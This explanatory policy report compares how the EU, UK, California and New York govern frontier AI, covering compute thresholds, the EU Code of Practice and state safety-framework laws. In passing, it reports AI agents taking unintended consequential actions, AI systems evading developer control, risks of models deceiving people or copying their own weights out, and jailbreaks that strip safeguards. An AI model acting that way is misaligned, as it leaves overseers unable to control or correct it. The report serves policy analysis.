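# Safe and trustworthy frontier AI as a shared goal of Europe and the United States

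## What the shared goal is and who pursues it

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have all endorsed safe and trustworthy frontier AI as a policy aim. Broadly, it means that people should be able to rely on the most capable AI systems and that those systems should not cause large-scale harm. The EU and the US committed themselves to trustworthy AI in a joint statement in 2021, and since 2023 governments on both sides of the Atlantic have applied the idea specifically to the most powerful models. Within the United States, California and New York have also passed their own laws.

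### Frontier models and training compute

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. Most of the models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning the same model can write software, translate a contract or help plan a laboratory experiment. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a description of the "frontier" of this technology. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the word to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems with harmful abilities.

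Which models meet that definition changes as the technology advances. A model at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary by the standards of 2026, and nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it. Lawmakers who want a fixed line have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a developer runs vast amounts of text, images and other data through the model and uses arithmetic to adjust its billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The total number of operations is written as a power of ten. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Training compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

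### The harms governments have in mind

The Bletchley signatories were concerned about people misusing models on purpose and about models behaving in ways humans did not intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, ministers set out what a "severe" risk would look like. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes two such cases. In one, a model meaningfully helps non-state actors, such as a terrorist group, make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. In the other, a model evades human oversight by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying itself and adapting without human help.

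In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament what the country's testing institute had found about AI and cyberattacks. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year, and most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

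Loss of human control was long the most speculative item on the list, but it became less so in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute reported incidents involving AI agents, models that use software tools and work through long tasks on their own. As Narayan described the cases, operators set an agent a task, left it to run for hours or days, and later found that it had taken consequential actions they had not intended. Because people chose the goal in each case and the agent chose the means, the incidents are good evidence that operators can lose track of how a model does its work, but weaker evidence about models that pursue aims of their own.

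### Trustworthiness, safety and security

These three words mean different things, though official texts often use them interchangeably. A government that prefers one of them is usually also choosing which harms to work on.

Trustworthiness is the broadest part of the shared goal. Two weeks before the 2021 joint statement, EU officials circulated a working draft, the Council of the EU's *Trade and Technology Council WG1*, which lists seven principles of trustworthy AI. These include privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and environmental well-being. Safety appears as half of one principle, "technical robustness and safety". The final statement left the list out. The two sides adopted the term "trustworthy AI" without settling what it meant, and promised only to seek "a mutual understanding" of the principles behind it.

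Safety means keeping AI systems from causing harm, but writers disagree about which harms to count. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* includes harms ranging from hiring software that marks down women's résumés to AI-engineered pathogens. In debates about frontier models, "safety" usually has a narrower meaning, close to preventing the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul.

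Security is about hostile actors. It can mean protecting a country from criminals, terrorists or foreign states that use AI, or protecting AI systems themselves from theft and tampering. It doesn't cover a biased hiring tool, because no hostile actor is involved. A model that escapes its operators' control fits the term awkwardly, since nobody is attacking.

Official statements from 2021 and 2025 both call for innovation in AI, but the aim paired with it has changed from a broad set of civic qualities to protection against threats. In the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the two sides affirmed their intention to develop AI systems that are "innovative and trustworthy". The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, co-chaired that meeting. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, gave the American aim as innovation in AI systems that remain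 "secure to our national security standards", in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

### The bodies that do the work

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models. It has the strongest legal powers of the three public bodies that matter most here. Under the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can act through the Office to demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

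Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no comparable authority. CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The department instructed it to reach voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. It was told to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors. These instructions don't give it the power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release.

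CAISI is also small and unsettled. It recently got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Its annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will bias the center's findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence.

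The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests frontier models and researches how people might use them for weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The UK government explained the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

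As of autumn 2026, the UK does all this without a general AI statute, and UK AISI depends on developers' consent for access to unreleased models. The government announced a package of AI security measures that October, but *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described its legislative part as "tweaks". Later that month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reported that calls for regulation were growing louder and that the institute was carefully balancing them against its working relationships abroad.

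### From Pittsburgh to the return of federal testing

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for senior officials, issued the 2021 statement at its first meeting, in Pittsburgh. The two sides stressed human rights and democratic values in AI and condemned social scoring, the practice of ranking citizens by their behaviour. They did not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI models.

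The 2023 Bletchley summit focused on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories of its declaration, including China, agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own national policies to address them.

Companies also made promises in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework, its written rules for measuring and limiting severe risks, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep those risks below the framework's thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed them, said regulation would have to accompany them. The next day, 27 countries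 and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, but China, which attended, did not sign.

The United States changed course in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). But he added that safety concerns need not all "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). Neither the US nor the UK signed the summit's declaration. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, while the British wanted it to address harder questions of national security (CSIS, *France's AI Action Summit*). The US renamed its institute in June.

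Federal testing came back into favour in 2026. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September, after reports of AI systems evading their developers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing".

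### One aim or several

Observers disagree about what the renaming means. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the US institute's core mission continuing under a new name. British officials said the same of their own institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

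Most of the evidence for continuity in Washington comes from the German Marshall Fund's analysis. Federal agencies must still apply human oversight and risk management to "high-impact" AI, under memos that partly mirror the language of the Biden years. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. The United States has also stayed in the international network of government testing institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name. On this reading, vocabulary is the main obstacle, and Europeans would make more progress in Washington by talking about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety.

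Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, rejects that interpretation and sees a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, judge that the second Trump administration's early decisions put the US "squarely at odds" with Europe's more cautious approach. They also warn against idealising the Biden years, when the US government rarely consulted Europeans on AI and national security and placed Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states under stricter licensing for AI chip exports than other EU members.

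CAISI's instructions partly support each camp. They list cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which also worry European governments, but omit loss of control. Britain still counts that as a risk. Ten days after renaming the UK institute, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

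The department also instructed CAISI to go beyond testing and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Vance had complained in Paris about the EU's rules on online content and data protection, so the department probably had European governments in mind.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two camps look at different things. Those who see continuity look mainly at the dangers governments test for, which overlap heavily, while those who see divergence look at what governments are prepared to require of developers. EU law allows the Commission to order a model off the market, whereas CAISI needs a developer's permission to examine one. It is an open question whether Europe and the United States share a goal if they agree about the dangers but have such different powers to act on them.

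## Deciding which models and developers are covered

The EU, California and New York all start with training compute to decide which models and companies their laws cover. The two states set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU does and also consider company size. A model below the threshold is exempt from most of the safety duties in these laws, however capable it is.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

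The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It reserves heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, for models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". Regulators can establish this with technical tools and benchmarks, but the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only "a handful of companies" were developing models in the systemic-risk category at the time.

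A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise while the model is still being trained. The law firm Pinsent Masons traces this to the Act's explanatory recitals, according to which training takes a good deal of planning, so providers should know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act's other duties apply to a model that is still being tested.

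The provider can use its notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The argument must be based on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary of the guidelines from Technology's Legal Edge. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so filing a weak one does not delay them.

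The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must weigh the criteria reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, the compute, benchmark results and commercial reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Designation lets the EU cover a model that is dangerous but cheap to train, provided officials notice it in time.

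Providers have longer to bring older models into compliance, generally until August 2027 for models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Many firms adapt another company's model instead of training their own, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a firm as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original had systemic risk, the firm takes on the heavier duties too. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

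A bank that fine-tunes a leading model on its own documents stays well below the one-third compute limit, so the rule does not apply to the vast majority of business customers. But compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. A small amount of fine-tuning, far below the limit, is often enough to strip out a model's safeguards.

### The American lines and the revenue test

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins a training run intended to exceed that threshold. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

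Only large developers have to write a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model. Size is judged by revenue, including that of affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a rich corporate group counts as "large", while a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little does not, even if it trains an equally powerful model.

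New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators then replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and dropped the law's coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

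The amended text, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. Both define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used or intends to use, so a firm that lightly modifies someone else's model appears to fall outside both definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models.

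The White House has not yet published its voluntary framework, so outsiders cannot tell how officials choose which models to examine. Earlier federal rules used a public threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it as the threshold for reporting, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule, used the same figure. The Trump administration abandoned both. The UK has no statutory threshold.

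### Working out the compute

The usual estimate of training compute is a short formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter contributed to the error and should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models the formula counts only the active parameters.

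Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is about seven times the EU threshold but below the threshold in California and New York.

That figure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. For the example model, the total is 3.2 × 10^12 operations per token. The model is 2.8 × 10^25 operations below the state threshold, so reinforcement learning on roughly nine trillion tokens would take it over.

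Both state laws count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU counts all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release. Its recitals specifically mention synthetic data (text generated by one model to train another), but the state definitions do not. If the developer in the example had used 3 × 10^25 operations to generate such text, the EU total would be 1.02 × 10^26, while the state total could arguably remain at 7.2 × 10^25.

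A strong model can fall below even the lower threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 was competitive with leading American systems at the time. The Commission would have to use its power of designation to cover such a model.

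### Frontier models below the state line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than the state threshold of 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

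A figure for pretraining alone would have little legal significance, because the statutes also count later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that Anthropic's number includes reinforcement learning and other later stages. The statutory total could still be higher, because developers sometimes build several releases on one pretrained model. The laws count the compute used for pretraining and for everything the developer does to the model afterwards, so a company that counted only the new training for each release would arrive at a smaller number.

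If Anthropic's count matches the legal one, the company probably remains covered, since a single model above 10^26 is enough to make it a frontier developer and "most" implies that there are exceptions. Vladimir Nesov guessed in a comment on the LessWrong post that the exceptions include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models.

The duties, however, depend mainly on the model. California could not demand a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold of 10^26 operations, or require Anthropic to report a critical safety incident that involved one. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with such models. This gap matters less while the leading companies publish safety information voluntarily, as the California legislature found they already did. But a developer that would rather not publish can avoid both state laws entirely by keeping every model below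 the threshold.

Better algorithms will widen the gap if the thresholds stay where they are. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put results from many tests on a single scale to compare models across several years. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train with 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that, well below the EU threshold of 10^25. Even if the rate were only threefold, the compute needed would fall below that threshold in a little over two years.

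### How many models pass each line

Fixed thresholds also become too broad over time. As developers buy more computing power, more models cross them, including many that are no longer near the frontier.

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. The number must be well above that now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

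Ten is a reasonable working figure for the state threshold, but it may be too high. Outsiders have to infer compute from clues such as prices and chip supplies, and Kaplan's article shows how wrong their estimates can be. Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered the estimate after the article appeared. The count for the EU threshold may instead be too low. Epoch AI warns that its projections become underestimates as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because developers are less likely to document their smaller models publicly.

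A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models small. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But developers would find such a rule awkward to follow, because they would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which rivals usually keep secret. The rule would also not cover models that reach the frontier with far less compute.

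### Other ways to draw the line

SB 53 includes useful criteria for comparing the alternatives. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must favour simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

Compute does well on the first two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as a way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, and advises regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time. Compute does badly on the third, at least for anyone without access to a developer's records.

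Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. But these tests require a trained model, so a developer might not learn that the law applies until training is finished. Results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities, and Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy within years, or even months.

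Developers have proposed pretraining loss as an intermediate measure for a related purpose, pacing AI development. It measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and researchers can use it to forecast how capable the model will be. As Kaplan points out, however, it does not reflect later reinforcement learning. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore miss the stage in which models gain much of their ability to solve scientific problems and write code.

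A threshold based on company size is easy to check from accounts and puts the burden on firms that can afford it. Used alone, it would cover a large retailer with a harmless model and miss a well-funded laboratory with no product. Even combined with a compute threshold, as in SB 53, it leaves out some developers that could cause serious harm. The California legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require further legislation.

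A test based on research spending would cover a laboratory that has no product, and it would reflect work on better algorithms, which a compute count misses. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, included a test of $500 million a year in AI research and development, alongside tests of company valuation, capital raised, revenue, compute and staff numbers, and a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems. Research spending is hard to account for because a conglomerate has to decide which of its engineers work on AI, and it has a reason to count few of them. A spending test would also miss a small team that matched the leaders while spending little.

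The EU's combination of a compute threshold and case-by-case decisions handles these trade-offs better than the state laws do. The threshold gives developers early notice, and the Commission can then exempt a model that turns out to be harmless or designate one that should be covered but falls below the threshold. California and New York have no comparable way to correct individual mistakes. California officials can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to enact it.

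Californian officials are now considering a much wider scope. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the choice of which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape the state's oversight for years. A week after the report appeared, the state published recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would make the 10^26 threshold much less important, but they would also cover the smaller companies behind the frontier that the legislature meant to spare in SB 53.

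## Writing the safety framework

Once a law covers a model, the developer must write down how it will find, measure and limit the risks. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice takes 40 pages to explain how to do this. California's SB 53 lists ten topics to cover, and New York's RAISE Act repeats them almost word for word. The Code requires far more evidence and reasoning than the two state laws, but most of it goes only to the AI Office, while the states require companies to publish what they write.

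### Who signed the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code to give companies a practical way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

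The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Few companies build models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter probably has no practical effect on many of the other signatories. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

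Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties (PPC Land, *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*), and had still not signed by the end of July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Act still applies to Meta, which has a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a version dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the Commission's list.

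### From named risks to risk tiers

Under the Code, a framework describes a company's general methods. The company applies these methods to each model and reports the results separately. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model that crosses the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

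The work begins with identifying risks. A developer considers possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which of them its model could cause on a large scale. Whatever else it finds, every signatory must assess four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
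- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then gathers outside evidence, such as research literature, expert interviews and records of past incidents. It tests the model, traces the steps by which the model could contribute to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a probability and a sum in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

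Next, the developer sets its risk tiers. A tier is a level of capability at which the developer thinks the danger increases, such as the ability to guide a beginner through a task that used to need an expert. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The framework describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, which gives officials some warning.

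The company uses the tiers in its acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough to go ahead. It can use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for the four named ones. It has to explain why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

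A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment from the beginning.

### Safeguards and the model's weights

The Code leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering users' requests and the model's answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards must withstand attempts to break them, including jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions.

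Most of these measures fail if someone steals the model's weights (its parameters). A thief can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The Code therefore has separate security rules, which apply until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

Each company must name the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and outside groups that are not working for a state. The Code defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with strong hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A foreign intelligence service could bring far more people and money, but the Code does not require the list to include states, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack.

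To meet its security goal, a company keeps a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and reviews at least every six months who and what can access them. It also checks the backgrounds of staff who could access the weights. The model itself is treated as a possible insider, so developers must run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to reduce the risk that it copies its own weights out. A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It can skip the security rules for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little.

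### The model report

Before a model goes on the EU market, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the most demanding document in the Code. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state when that reasoning would no longer hold. The report compares the risks with and without safeguards and gives all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random samples make it harder for the developer to show officials only its best examples. The report also includes any available reports by outside evaluators and the developer's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

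The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If officials think the company is acting in good faith, they can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. They do not have to approve the report before launch. For its most capable models, a company generally updates the report every six months, and sooner if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

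A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no other reason to expect more risk. Companies therefore do not have to repeat the whole process for every minor release.

The framework also sets out who in the company is responsible for managing risk. The Code suggests a structure familiar from banking. The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not run research or products. A board committee oversees the process, and an internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether it works. Companies can organise themselves differently, but the AI Office will presume that those using this structure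 have met the requirement.

### What California and New York require

The two states begin with a definition of the harm they want to prevent. In the text of SB 53 published by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

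- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. New York uses the same definition.

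These harms overlap with the risks the Code names, except manipulation, which neither state includes. The Code also sets no minimum number of victims. A model that helped criminals carry out many small cyberattacks could cause great damage in total without any single incident reaching California's thresholds, but the Code would require the developer to consider the combined effect.

A framework in either state must cover ten topics, including the thresholds a company uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights, its internal governance and the risks of using its own models internally. The company reviews the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

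| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must write** | A framework with risk tiers, acceptance criteria, safeguards and responsibilities, and a detailed report on each model | A framework on ten topics and a transparency report on each new model | The same, but with the framework "in detail", plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
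| **What it must publish** | Summaries of both documents, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework and the transparency report, with some redactions | The same as in California |
| **Who receives it** | The AI Office gets both documents in full | The public gets the published documents; the Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of risks from internal use | The public gets the published documents; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets the internal-use summaries and the ownership statement |
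| **Whistleblower protection** | Not retaliating is an example of good practice; EU whistleblower law applies separately | A ban on retaliation, and an anonymous reporting channel at large developers | None in the Act |
| **Does the law judge the content?** | Yes: the framework must be state of the art and the risks acceptable | Barely: it must cover the topics, and the company must keep to it | Barely, though the state office can add reporting rules |

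California's whistleblower rules are the strongest of the three, but they protect only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also send anonymous whistleblowers monthly updates on the investigation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found whistleblower protections in most of them and named New York's RAISE Act as an exception. The German Marshall Fund notes that New York's existing whistleblower laws may fill the gap.

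The last row of the table shows the most important difference. Under the Code, a developer has to defend its choices, and the Commission can demand further safeguards if it finds those choices inadequate. In California, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a compliant framework, makes misleading claims about it or breaks it. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards. A company could probably comply even if it set a very high threshold and wrote that its chief executive would decide what to do beyond it.

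New York goes slightly further than California. The New York State Senate's text requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's law requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. The new office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. Its power mainly covers information and does not clearly extend to setting limits on risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

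### A model that might help a novice make a biological weapon

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code trains a model that exceeds every compute threshold, and early tests suggest the model may be able to help a beginner make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier for this situation. A model reaches Tier 2 for CBRN risks if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with only basic technical training and enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means the help must go beyond what these people could have achieved with the tools available in 2021.

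The Code calls for the most evidence. The developer has to test the model at least as skilfully as a malicious user would and, where appropriate, test a version with as few safeguards as possible. One suitable method is a human uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The developer then tests whether the safeguards withstand attack. Independent evaluators normally have to run tests too, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

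Neither state lists the evidence a developer needs, so the developer follows the methods in its own framework. It must still decide whether the model creates a catastrophic risk under the statute's definition, which depends on whether the model gives expert-level help, whether more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, and whether the same information is available from sources other than AI models. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, excluding AI models stops a developer from excusing its model on the grounds that rival chatbots already give similar help.

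The early results may fall just short of the tier. The Code requires the developer to allow for better prompting, later training and errors in the tests before concluding that the model is below the tier, but it does not specify how large this margin should be. California and New York do not require a margin. OpenAI describes a cautious approach, in which it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence because it could not rule this out.

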